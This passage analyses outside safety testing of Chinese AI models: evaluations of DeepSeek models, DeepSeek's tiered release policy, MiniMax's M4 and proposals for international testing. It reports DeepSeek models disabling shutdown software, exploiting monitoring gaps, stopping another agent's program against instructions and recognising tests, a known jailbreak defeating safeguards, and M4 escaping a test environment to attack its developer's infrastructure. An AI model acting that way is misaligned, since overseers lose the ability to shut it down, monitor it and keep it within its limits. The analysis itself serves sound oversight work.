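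Fangcun said it had received no funding, free computing resources or non-public access from DeepSeek. It ran 34 evaluations through the company's public API between 4 and 25 October, according to AsiaOne, which carried the same report. The evaluations tested whether an agent based on the model would exceed a user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. The updated model came out on 17 October, so Fangcun presumably spent the first two weeks on the earlier DeepSeek models it used for comparison.

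The results resemble Concordia's. The new model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But it still disabled its shutdown software in many cases, followed deceptive instructions during long tasks and exploited gaps in monitoring. In one task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun also noticed that the model often seemed to recognise the tests.

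Fangcun's 39 percent and Concordia's 40 percent for shutdown interference come from different models and different tests, so their similarity doesn't confirm a single rate. Fangcun also used DeepSeek's public service, so Concordia's figure with guardrails, 12 percent, may be the closer comparison. In both tests, DeepSeek's recent models sometimes resisted shutdown, and one of the testers had no financial reason to protect the company.

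Fangcun was much faster than Concordia and tested a model that people were using. In the week after its release, V4.1 Flash-1017 was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models. Concordia covered more ground, including biological and chemical risks, and could compare the model with and without guardrails. Fangcun may also have had conflicts of interest. It helped DeepSeek's competitor Tencent test a model that came out ten days after Fangcun's DeepSeek tests ended, so it may have been working for or with Tencent at the same time.

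Foreign testers had found weak safeguards in V4 Pro before Concordia did. The American research group FAR.AI called its built-in protections brittle across high-risk areas, as Stan reports. Neo Research bypassed them with a widely known, three-year-old jailbreak, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Kimi K2.6 resisted the same attack. Concordia's evaluation gave DeepSeek's customers figures from an evaluator that DeepSeek itself had chosen.

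#### Concordia's monitoring platform

Concordia had published risk scores for DeepSeek's models before DeepSeek hired it. Concordia regularly tests models from Chinese and foreign developers through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it calls the first third-party platform of its kind in China. Repeated tests can show whether models are becoming safer, which a single evaluation of one model version cannot do.

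The platform combines test results into a risk index for each of four areas. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest index recorded had risen over the previous year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices, which implies that the index reflects safeguards as well as ability. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell in some areas.

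In May 2026 Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. The new version's methods may account for part of the increase, since the report came only weeks after the launch.

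Readers can use the platform to check Concordia's independence. If its scores for DeepSeek's models improved after the commission and other testers did not get similar results, that would be a reason for doubt. Fangcun and CAISI can test the same models and publish their own figures.

### Whether DeepSeek was the first

Other Chinese developers had worked with outside safety testers before DeepSeek did. Stan reports that Tencent tested its Hy4 model with two safety firms, Fangcun and Alice, before release. Tencent (2026) launched Hy4 on 4 November, three weeks before Concordia's assessment appeared, and said it would publish the weights and system cards (documents describing a model and its tests) in the following days. Zhipu had also involved universities and security firms in its work on GLM-5.3 in August.

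Tencent's arrangement was better timed than DeepSeek's, but it is unclear whether Tencent paid the two firms, what access they had, or whether they could publish without its approval. Stan dates the work to November, which would have left very little time before the launch on the fourth, unless "release" means the publication of the weights.

DeepSeek may have been the first Chinese developer to pay an outside organisation for a broad assessment of systemic risks and give up control over its publication. Concordia does not claim this, though it does claim that its monitoring platform was the first of its kind in China, and an earlier commission could have remained private. The terms matter more as a precedent than whether DeepSeek was first. Other developers could easily adopt the fixed fee and the lack of a veto, and could apply both to a model they have not yet released.

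### The six questions

| Question | Concordia's assessment of V4 Pro 0813 | Fangcun's test of V4.1 Flash-1017 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Concordia AI | Fangcun AI |
| Who chooses and pays? | DeepSeek, for a fee fixed in advance | Fangcun chose the model; no funding from DeepSeek |
| At what stage? | After release; results 15 weeks after the weights | After release; results within ten days |
| With what access? | Black-box API, with and without guardrails | Public API only |
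| Who decides on publication? | Concordia; DeepSeek gave up review and veto | Fangcun |
| What follows from a bad result? | No agreed consequence reported; the weights were already public | No consequence reported; DeepSeek did not immediately comment |

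## Developers' own release policies and the place of outside testers in them

A release policy sets out when a developer will launch a model and in what form. DeepSeek published one on 3 December 2026, a week after Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro, and explained for the first time when it would withhold a model's weights. Outside evaluators can contribute evidence under this policy, but DeepSeek makes the release decision, and no published account of the policy mentions a requirement to involve them. MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have also announced limits on their models, but in far less detail.

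### DeepSeek's policy

The 12-page document is called the DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary (DeepSeek AI系统性风险管理政策摘要). DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework for assessing and managing risks from its models, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The public text is only a summary, so DeepSeek's staff may work under more detailed, unpublished rules.

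观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the policy document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, and relies on copies saved by social media users. Press accounts give no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have been correcting the file, and Ma's 8 December article in Global Times still treats the policy as current. But the episode shows that little binds a company to rules it writes and publishes itself.

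DeepSeek begins the document by defending open weights. It argues that they speed up research, let users keep control of their data and reduce dependence on any single provider. It also argues that they let outsiders inspect a model and verify its behaviour, which is true, but only after the model is released.

#### The four risk areas

The policy covers four areas:

- **Cyberattacks:** the ability to launch attacks on a large scale.
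- **Chemical and biological risks:** making it easier to design, develop, obtain, release or spread such weapons.
- **Harmful manipulation:** persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or influencing people who make important decisions.
- **Loss of control:** a situation in which humans can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

The definition of loss of control is broad. According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, it includes self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and the pursuit of power. The shutdown interference that Concordia found in V4 Pro would fit this definition.

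In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do so, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

China's binding standard for chatbots mostly omits these areas, so DeepSeek has set itself tests that no Chinese regulator is known to require.

#### Separate approval for weights and hosted services

DeepSeek distributes models through its website and API and as downloadable weights, and it assesses the two channels separately. ChinaTechNews reports that each channel needs its own approval, so a model that DeepSeek clears for its website does not automatically qualify for release as open weights.

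Before it releases a model's weights, DeepSeek must test the model in all four areas without the guardrails of its hosted service, the way people who download it would run it.

The open-weight framework by Concordia and Zhipu calls for developers to test a model before release by fine-tuning it for harmful behavior. Accounts of DeepSeek's policy do not mention this step. Without it, the tested model keeps its trained refusals, so DeepSeek could underestimate what a skilled attacker would get from the weights.

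### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading models available only through a controlled interface. Based on this comparison, it assigns the model a tier (L1, L2 or L3) in each risk area. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) stresses that the overall benchmark ranking does not determine the tier. A mediocre general model could therefore face the strictest rules if it were exceptionally good at hacking.

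| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A routine safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the leading controlled-access models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a completed test without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
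| L3 | Equal to or above the leading controlled-access models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), at L2 DeepSeek prioritises safeguards that still work after release. This favours changes to the model itself over filters on DeepSeek's servers.

A red-line analysis examines how close a model comes to causing an unacceptable outcome. DeepSeek takes its red lines from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework by Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The five red lines span the four areas, and each covers where someone uses the model, who poses the threat, and what the model enables them to do. DeepSeek also records how severe and likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is, and how much the model adds to the danger, alone and cumulatively.

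DeepSeek will not go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists three options: pausing the release, switching to another version of the model, and removing the dangerous capability.

#### An invented model

Suppose that DeepSeek wants to release the weights of a model called Songhe in March. For simplicity, each risk area has one test, scored out of 100. ChinaTechNews reports that in practice DeepSeek relies on expert judgment rather than fixed numerical limits.

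| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Leading controlled-access model | Songhe | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 75 | 78 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 55 | 70 | 58 | L2 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 65 | 44 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 55 | 35 | L1 |

The process could then go as follows:

1. DeepSeek tests Songhe in all four areas without guardrails. The results for manipulation and loss of control are satisfactory, and these areas need no further analysis.
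2. For chemical and biological risks, DeepSeek carries out a red-line analysis. It trains the model to refuse more dangerous requests and considers giving a few partners access first.
3. For cyberattacks, the red-line analysis finds that Songhe could help a small group shut down a power company. There is no safety margin, so DeepSeek cannot release the weights.
4. DeepSeek assesses the hosted service separately. If guardrails and account checks reduce the risk enough, it can offer Songhe on its website and through its API.
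5. DeepSeek can try to remove the dangerous hacking skills and test the new version for release as open weights.

One L3 result is enough to block the weights, even though Songhe is unremarkable in two of the four areas.

#### Where DeepSeek's recent models might fall

Concordia placed V4 Pro below the best open-weight model in every area it tested, so under the new policy V4 Pro would probably have been rated L1 in all of them, despite its shutdown interference and weak resistance to jailbreaks. DeepSeek's routine assessment should have found both problems, but an L1 rating would not have required a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

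V4.1-Flash might have faced much stricter rules if DeepSeek had based its tier on CyberGym alone. It outscored GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on that test, which would have put it in L3 for cyberattacks. But GLM-5.3 also beat Fable 5 on CyberGym and trailed it on ExploitBench. A model's tier can depend on which benchmarks DeepSeek chooses, and none of the accounts gives a fixed list of them.

### A limit that moves with competitors

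The main weakness of these tiers is that a model can move to a lower one without becoming safer. If a competitor released an open-weight model by September that scored 80 for cyberattacks and 60 for chemical and biological risks, Songhe, which scored 78 and 58, would be L1 in all four areas. DeepSeek could then release Songhe's weights after a routine assessment, even though its own analysis in March had found that the model could help shut down a power company.

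DeepSeek could still refuse under its general rule against unacceptable risks, but a new model with the same abilities as Songhe would not need the red-line analysis that revealed the danger.

The problem would grow if other developers adopted similar rules. Each release of a stronger open-weight model would raise the threshold for scrutinizing other developers' models, so the least careful developer would largely determine how much scrutiny those models received. A careless release by an American or European company would have the same effect.

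Another problem is that the L3 limit rises with the capability of the leading controlled-access models. The companies behind these models keep control of them, so they may reasonably offer a capability that would be too dangerous as open weights. An open-weight model with somewhat less capability then needs to meet only the L2 conditions.

#### The case for comparing models

Using such a measure still makes sense, because an attacker who can download a stronger model gains little from a weaker one. If DeepSeek withheld the weaker model, it would lose users to the stronger one without making anyone much safer. This argument works best when the two models are similar, since a weaker model that is much cheaper to run could still let more people carry out an attack.

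Comparing two models is also easier than judging one on its own. Evaluators can run the same tests on both and see which does better, but they do not agree on what score makes a model dangerous. A fixed limit could be too high to catch a dangerous model, or so low that developers would soon abandon it.

The tiers also direct attention to the models that would add most to what attackers can already download. DeepSeek's top threshold is stricter than that of the framework by Concordia and Zhipu, which recommends a third-party audit only for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones. DeepSeek places a model that equals them in its strictest tier, though that tier does not require an outside audit.

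Outsiders can also check part of the classification. Once DeepSeek has released a model, any competent laboratory can compare it with other open-weight models and dispute its tier, but it cannot check a safety margin that DeepSeek has recorded only internally.

The best version of the policy would keep the comparison but also require a red-line analysis for any model with certain abilities, whatever the comparison shows. DeepSeek's requirement to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk may be a step in this direction, because many small increases can add up. It is unclear from the accounts how this record affects a decision.

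### Who decides

DeepSeek has set up an AI science and technology ethics committee to oversee its AI risk management policy. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Any release of weights at L2 or L3 needs the committee's approval. The committee also reviews major changes to the policy and receives reports on risk assessments and serious incidents.

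The committee can invite outside experts when necessary. It is unclear from accounts of the policy who decides when this is necessary, or whether the experts would have a vote or see the full test results. An invited expert could improve a decision by asking awkward questions, but would not be a substitute for an independent evaluator, because the company can choose not to invite one.

Some regular members, particularly those from the product and operations teams, also have a direct interest in launching new models. They are useful members because they know how people use the models and would have to carry out any restrictions. It would be a problem if they could outvote the safety staff, but press accounts don't include the committee's voting rules. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek keeps the teams that evaluate models separate from those that manage releases. This makes it harder for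 a product manager to influence a test, but doesn't prevent one from arguing for a launch in the committee.

刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether AI companies will keep safety promises they wrote themselves when those promises conflict with their commercial interests. DeepSeek would face such a conflict if a competitor were about to release a similar model and the red-line analysis were inconclusive.

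DeepSeek could also have a commercial reason to withhold a model's weights, since offering the model only through its own API brings in revenue that would otherwise go partly to companies hosting the weights. If DeepSeek does withhold a model, outsiders will need to see at least some of the analysis to know whether safety was the real reason.

### The role of third-party evaluation

The published accounts mention three ways in which outsiders can contribute:

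- Outside experts can advise the ethics committee, if it invites them.
- The documents that accompany a model must summarise its evaluation results, 含外部评测 ("including external evaluations").
- After a release, DeepSeek monitors public reports and research about its models, and accepts reports of problems through published contact channels.

The second point probably requires DeepSeek only to summarise any external evaluations that exist, though it could mean that every model needs one. The accounts mention no duty to commission an evaluation, and no rules on who would conduct it, when it would take place or how much access the evaluator would have.

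This is still more than DeepSeek promised in the Chinese industry's December 2024 commitments. It also improves on the Seoul text in one respect, because DeepSeek would have to publish a summary of outside results, while the Seoul text asks signatories only to consider such results.

The summary would be most useful if it also covered evaluations that DeepSeek had not commissioned, such as Fangcun AI's. If DeepSeek could choose which results to include, it could leave out the unfavourable ones. DeepSeek publishes the model card at the same time as the weights, so Concordia's assessment of V4 Pro came too late for the original card. To have an outside result on launch day, DeepSeek would need to give an evaluator access beforehand.

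#### What DeepSeek promises to publish

DeepSeek will publish a model card with every general-purpose model, and a technical report where appropriate. 程 lists the minimum contents:

- the model's name, version, provider and release date
- its architecture, the types of input and output it handles, its size and how much text it can process at once
- how DeepSeek distributes it, and under what licence
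- its intended uses and known limitations
- a description of the training data and of how DeepSeek handled personal information in it
- confirmation that DeepSeek has evaluated it under the policy, with the risk areas covered, a summary of the results, the main conclusions and the reasons for releasing it

If DeepSeek keeps this promise, readers will know much more about its future models than they did about V4. The reasons for a release are particularly useful because critics can challenge specific claims in them.

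However, the most important evidence may remain private. DeepSeek has to document the safety margin of an L3 model internally, but ChinaTechNews notes that the company does not commit to publishing the full analysis. Withholding some details is reasonable, since a precise account of how a model could help build a weapon might be dangerous. An independent auditor could examine the confidential records and publish only a conclusion.

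Such an auditor could check many things under DeepSeek's policy, including whether the company had completed the tests without guardrails, compared the model with the right competitors and obtained the committee's approval. Most of these checks would require access to records and staff but no new experiments.

The publication duties also apply only to models that DeepSeek releases, so readers might never learn that it had withheld a model, or why. They also might not learn about dangers from a model that DeepSeek was still training or using internally. The policy provides for assessments at key stages of training and for protecting the weights against theft, but its reported tier rules concern release.

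### MiniMax's limits on M4

Before MiniMax launched its flagship model M4 in early December 2026, the model combined several vulnerabilities during tests and training to break out of a closed test environment, gained greater control over an outside machine and attacked the company's own infrastructure. Ma reports that MiniMax responded by strengthening its internal security. Testing the model after release could not have prevented these incidents.

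M4 also found and fixed serious, previously unknown flaws in production-grade open-source software. MiniMax withheld some capabilities from the public version and reserved them for a limited number of "compliant domestic research institutions".

Ma describes these outside institutions as recipients of the withheld capabilities, not as evaluators. They could use the access to test M4, and their findings would be valuable if MiniMax let them publish. There are no reports that the company has asked them to approve the release or check its restrictions.

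It is unclear whether MiniMax restricted M4 with a filter on its servers or by changing the model itself. If it changed the model, an outside laboratory could test whether further training restores the missing abilities, preferably before the weights were public.

### The other developers

观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent will reduce the cyberattack capabilities of their advanced models to limit the risks of releasing weights. The report does not describe the methods or give a threshold for release. Ma adds that Moonshot has reportedly announced new restrictions against misuse, but does not say what they are. Zhipu has not announced a comparable policy of its own, but it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and helped write the open-weight framework with Concordia.

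| Developer | Does an outsider test the model? | Does an outsider approve the release? | Who gets information or special access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Permitted, but not required as far as reported | No; outside experts may advise | The public, through model cards |
| MiniMax | None reported for M4 | None reported | Selected Chinese research institutions |
| Alibaba | None reported under the new measures | None reported | The public, through its announcement |
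| Tencent | Two safety firms tested Hy4 before release | None reported | The public, through promised system cards |
| Moonshot | None reported under the new restrictions | None reported | The public, through its reported announcement |
| Zhipu | Universities and security firms worked with GLM-5.3 | None reported | Security partners, before the weights came out |

The table compares a written policy with single releases and brief announcements, so an empty record for Alibaba or Moonshot may reflect limited reporting. Tencent has the clearest example of outside safety testing before release, and DeepSeek has the most detailed rules. None of the six developers is known to have given an outsider the power to stop a release.

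Liu Wei, the researcher quoted in Global Times, sees the new restrictions as evidence of Chinese companies' "transparency and responsibility". That description fits DeepSeek's promised model cards and MiniMax's disclosure of M4's attacks reasonably well, but fits the other announcements less well, because readers learn little from a promise to reduce a model's hacking ability until someone measures how much remains. Alibaba and Tencent could invite an outside laboratory to measure this before they release the weights; otherwise, the first independent check will come from people who download them.

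### The six questions

| Question | DeepSeek's policy, as reported | MiniMax's release of M4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | DeepSeek; external evaluations are optional | MiniMax; no outside evaluator reported |
| Who chooses and pays? | No rule reported for outside evaluators | MiniMax selects the institutions that get special access; payment not reported |
| At what stage? | During training, before release and at major updates; no stage set for outsiders | During training and in benchmark tests |
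| With what access? | Without guardrails for open weights; outsiders' access not specified | Withheld capabilities for selected Chinese institutions |
| Who decides on publication? | DeepSeek, which must summarise results but can keep the full analysis private | MiniMax, which disclosed some alarming results itself |
| What follows from a bad result? | DeepSeek pauses the release, changes the version or removes the capability | MiniMax restricted the public version and strengthened its own security |

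## Chinese proposals for international evaluation bodies

Since 2023, China's government has called in international documents for testing of AI risks. In July 2026 it founded an intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose listed functions do not include testing models. Scientists have made most of the more specific proposals, such as having countries accept each other's test results. The United States expects to discuss pre-release testing in a new government dialogue with China, but China's published summary of it does not mention testing.

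These proposals differ a good deal in status:

| Proposal | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Official aspiration |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | July 2025 | Official aspiration |
| WAICO agreement | July 2026 | Treaty, binding on states that ratify it |
| US-China AI dialogue | Agreed in May 2026 | Political agreement between the two governments |
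| Mutual recognition of test results | March 2026 | Suggestion by Zhou Bowen, who chairs a national standards group |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Since 2023 | Personal views of the scientists who sign |
| World Internet Conference report | November 2026 | Expert recommendations that bind nobody |

### The Initiative and the Action Plan

Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Its main phrase on testing is 推动建立风险等级测试评估体系 ("promote the establishment of a testing and evaluation system based on risk levels"). This could mean one international system or a separate one in each country, and the text does not specify who would do the testing. The Initiative also supports discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI, but does not assign it model testing. Two years later, China submitted the same text to a UN commission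 on science and technology (China, 2025), so the government evidently still supported it.

Concordia AI reports that the Global AI Governance Action Plan was released in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Premier Li Qiang opened. The plan calls for a 人工智能风险测试评估体系 ("system for testing and evaluating AI risks"). It also calls for sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies, which is useful because a dangerous model released in one country can cause harm in another within hours. Like the Initiative, the Action Plan sets no deadline and gives testers no right of access.

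Neither document creates duties for companies, so DeepSeek or Alibaba could refuse every outside test without violating either. The documents are mainly useful in diplomacy, because Chinese negotiators can hardly reject risk testing in principle when their own government has called for it twice.

### What WAICO may do

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the WAICO agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, a year after Beijing proposed the organisation. In *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and global governance on AI. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article, which helps to settle whether WAICO may evaluate models, set standards or only bring governments together.

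#### Evaluating models

WAICO's functions, listed in Article 3, include matching supply and demand for AI among members, building members' capacity to use AI, supporting open-source development and cooperating with other international organisations. Testing is not on the list. One of the purposes in Article 2 is to address AI risks collectively, which is broad enough to justify work on evaluation but does not require it.

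WAICO could still move into testing. Its decision-making Council can create subsidiary bodies, and the organisation can earn money from "cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean paid services. These rules might allow a testing laboratory, but Magliveras describes no rule that would entitle such a laboratory to see a model before release.

#### Setting standards

WAICO has a clearer role in standards. Article 3 allows it to "align and coordinate" members' governance rules and technical standards, promote interoperability and share best practices. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary by the regional communications body RCC, also lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions. Coordinating standards is a weaker role than writing them. Magliveras speculates that WAICO could eventually produce binding principles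 and guidelines.

If WAICO does align its members' tests, the result will depend largely on which tests it chooses. Harmonising technical standards could mean adopting a common test for cyberattack capabilities, which would be valuable to countries that cannot afford to develop their own. It could also mean China promoting its national standard for chatbots, which is mostly about content.

#### Bringing governments together

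WAICO is a forum for governments and deals only with civilian AI. Its Council meets in plenary session at least once a year and decides by consensus where it can. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough, so China has no veto under this rule.

Besides members' contributions, WAICO may accept money from corporations and individuals, as long as the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's work. If WAICO ever tested models, a donation from a developer would create much the same conflict of interest as a developer's payment to a private evaluator.

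The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, and a signature alone does not make a country a full participant. Magliveras points out that WAICO could therefore start work with three members and remain very small if the other signatories are slow to ratify.

### Who the members are

Twenty-nine countries signed on the first day. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African countries. Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos also signed that day. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam had signed by 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to at least 37.

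Any state may apply to join WAICO, but no major Western democracy was among the founders. The United States and Britain, which have the most experienced government testers, are therefore outside it, and China is the only signatory with several leading frontier developers. Kenya is an exception to the division between WAICO and the international network of safety institutes. It signed the WAICO agreement and was a founding member of the network, so it could in principle share each group's testing methods with the other.

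WAICO's early programme focuses more on access to AI than on its dangers. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xi offered people from developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, as well as cooperation centres with the African Union and the Southeast Asian group ASEAN. China released an action plan on AI cooperation the day after the signing. The plan's eight areas include data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

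This emphasis probably suits most members. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva earlier in July, governments prioritized building capacity, while most non-government groups ranked safety first. A country with few AI engineers has good reason to want training before addressing the risk that a frontier model could escape human control. But powerful open-weight models are available in those countries too, and many of those countries have no institution that could test such a model.

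### Proposals from scientists and semi-official bodies

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, who sign joint statements on extreme risks. Their first statement, from October 2023, supports outside testing much more firmly than any official Chinese text. It called on governments to require independent third-party audits of frontier developers' information security and model safety. It also called for mandatory registration of models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies and derivatives. This registration requirement would have closed the gap that China's registration system leaves for open weights.

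Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi were among the Chinese signatories. Later statements took the same position. In Venice in September 2024, the participants proposed that developers show national authorities that their most capable models are safe, and that countries fund research on verifying such claims. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for third-party evaluations before deployment.

These statements show that some of China's most respected computer scientists want compulsory outside testing, but not that the government or the companies agree. Yao later promoted CnAISDA, whose founding proposals contain no comparable demand, perhaps because a body that needs government support has to be more careful than a group of scientists.

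The World Internet Conference report that Zeng co-led in November 2026 proposes shared evaluation tools and cooperation on emergency response. Shared tools would let a laboratory in one country repeat a test from another, and emergency cooperation would let governments warn each other when a released model turned out to be dangerous. A warning would be more convincing if the country receiving it could quickly check the finding with the shared tools.

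#### An agency like the one for nuclear energy

Several people Graylin met at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 raised, unprompted, the idea of an international standard for safety evaluation. They modeled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to nuclear sites, and thought it might be linked to the UN. Graylin considers this the most concrete opening for multilateral work he encountered, but he does not name these people or describe their positions, so their influence is hard to judge.

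The comparison with nuclear energy has limits. IAEA inspectors can measure uranium at a known site, whereas a model's weights can be copied in minutes and stored anywhere. An AI agency could check a model at its developer's premises before release but could not track it afterwards. Moreover, Graylin's contacts supported a common standard, which countries could adopt without admitting inspectors.

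The observers disagree about how ready China is for such cooperation. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that controlling information was still the priority, and he expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress. He thinks joint work against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks is more likely to succeed. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, saw a "major evolution in thinking" since 2025 and a growing network of Chinese institutions that can run evaluations. Both could be right, since Graylin was describing regulators and developers, while Triolo was mostly describing research institutions. Graylin's evidence matters more for outside testing, because research institutions cannot make developers hand over their models.

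### How mutual recognition would work

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts results from approved laboratories in another without repeating the tests. Governments already do this for some computer security products through the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, whose members accept each other's security certificates, though generally only up to a fairly basic depth of testing.

Zhou Bowen suggested exploring mutual recognition for AI in March 2026, at the first meeting of TC260's working group on AI safety. Accounts of the meeting give no procedure. For a Chinese model that a company also wants to offer in Britain, it might work as follows:

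1. The two governments agree on what to measure, such as whether a model can break into a company's network.
2. They fix the conditions, including the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and whether the testers first train away the model's refusals.
3. Each government names laboratories that it considers competent, and the other accepts or rejects them.
4. The laboratories test the same open-weight model. If the Chinese laboratory reports that it completes 12 of 40 tasks and the British one reports 25, they look for the cause before going further.
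5. The Chinese developer gives its new model to a Chinese laboratory before release. The laboratory records a digital fingerprint of the weights, runs the tests and sends the result to both governments.
6. Britain uses this result instead of running its own full test. It can repeat some of the tasks after release, and stop accepting results from a laboratory that proves unreliable.

Each government would still make its own decision. China and Britain could agree that a model completes 12 of 40 tasks while only Britain considers this too dangerous.

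The main advantage for developers is that an unreleased model never has to leave the country. A Chinese company is unlikely to give a model's weights to a foreign government before release, but it might accept testing by a Chinese laboratory. Foreign governments would then learn about a dangerous open-weight model while its developer could still decide not to release it.

#### What each side would have to trust

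Britain would need to trust that the Chinese laboratory was free to report problems it found. Shanghai AI Laboratory is an obvious candidate, and Triolo calls it perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China. But it is a state-backed developer with commercial operations, and Triolo found little public evidence that it could demand access to other developers' models before release. Graylin says DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. If so, a state-backed laboratory testing DeepSeek's models would be evaluating a company in which the state has a financial interest.

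China would also have doubts about foreign laboratories, particularly American ones, which it might suspect of exaggerating the dangers of Chinese models. The joint tests in step 4 would help both sides check for such bias, because the same open-weight model should get about the same score at every laboratory. They would not detect a laboratory that was honest in joint tests but lenient when it tested a new model alone.

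Both sides would also have to know that the tested model was the released one. If the weights are open, anyone can check this by comparing the hash of the published file with the one in the report. If the model is closed and runs on its developer's servers, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the developer has replaced the tested model.

Secrecy may be the hardest problem. If test questions leak, a developer can train its model on them, which makes the score worthless. Tests of biological weapons capabilities can contain dangerous information, and a government's best cyber tests may reveal how its hackers work. Governments would therefore probably share their simpler tests and withhold the most revealing ones, as they do with computer security products. The shared results would then be least informative about the most dangerous abilities.

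A speaker at a session on cooperation at the Shanghai conference argued that countries could work together without much trust. Graylin reports that the proposal relied on shared terms and procedures, backed by mutual recognition and common sets of tests. Its precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to avoid collisions. The comparison is encouraging because the two navies expected to remain enemies. However, compliance is harder to check in AI, because a government cannot observe a foreign laboratory the way a captain can observe another ship. It can at least test open-weight models after their release.

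Mutual recognition would become more important if Beijing restricted access to China's best models. If a model never left China, foreign governments would have to rely on Chinese tests that they could not check. Graylin cites press reports from July 2026 that Beijing was considering such restrictions, but the heads of Chinese laboratories told him they had felt no pressure to stop publishing weights.

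### The US-China dialogue

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a government dialogue about AI during Trump's visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026. The two governments had not formally discussed AI risks since 2024, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, which would be very difficult as long as companies in both countries publish model weights. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two sides should "check brakes before setting off", which hints at testing but does not propose it.

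Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue among the results and gives its purpose as exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits. The list sets the next exchange for November and adds a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents, but it does not mention testing. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the American side calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from getting worse.

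In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This is the clearest official statement that model testing belongs in the dialogue, but it comes only from the US government. Xinhua's wording is broad enough to include testing, and China's own proposals ask for testing systems, so Beijing would probably not object to the subject.

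An exchange of best practices would also be a modest result. American and Chinese officials could explain how they design tests without sharing models or scores. This could still be a first step towards common methods, which mutual recognition would require.

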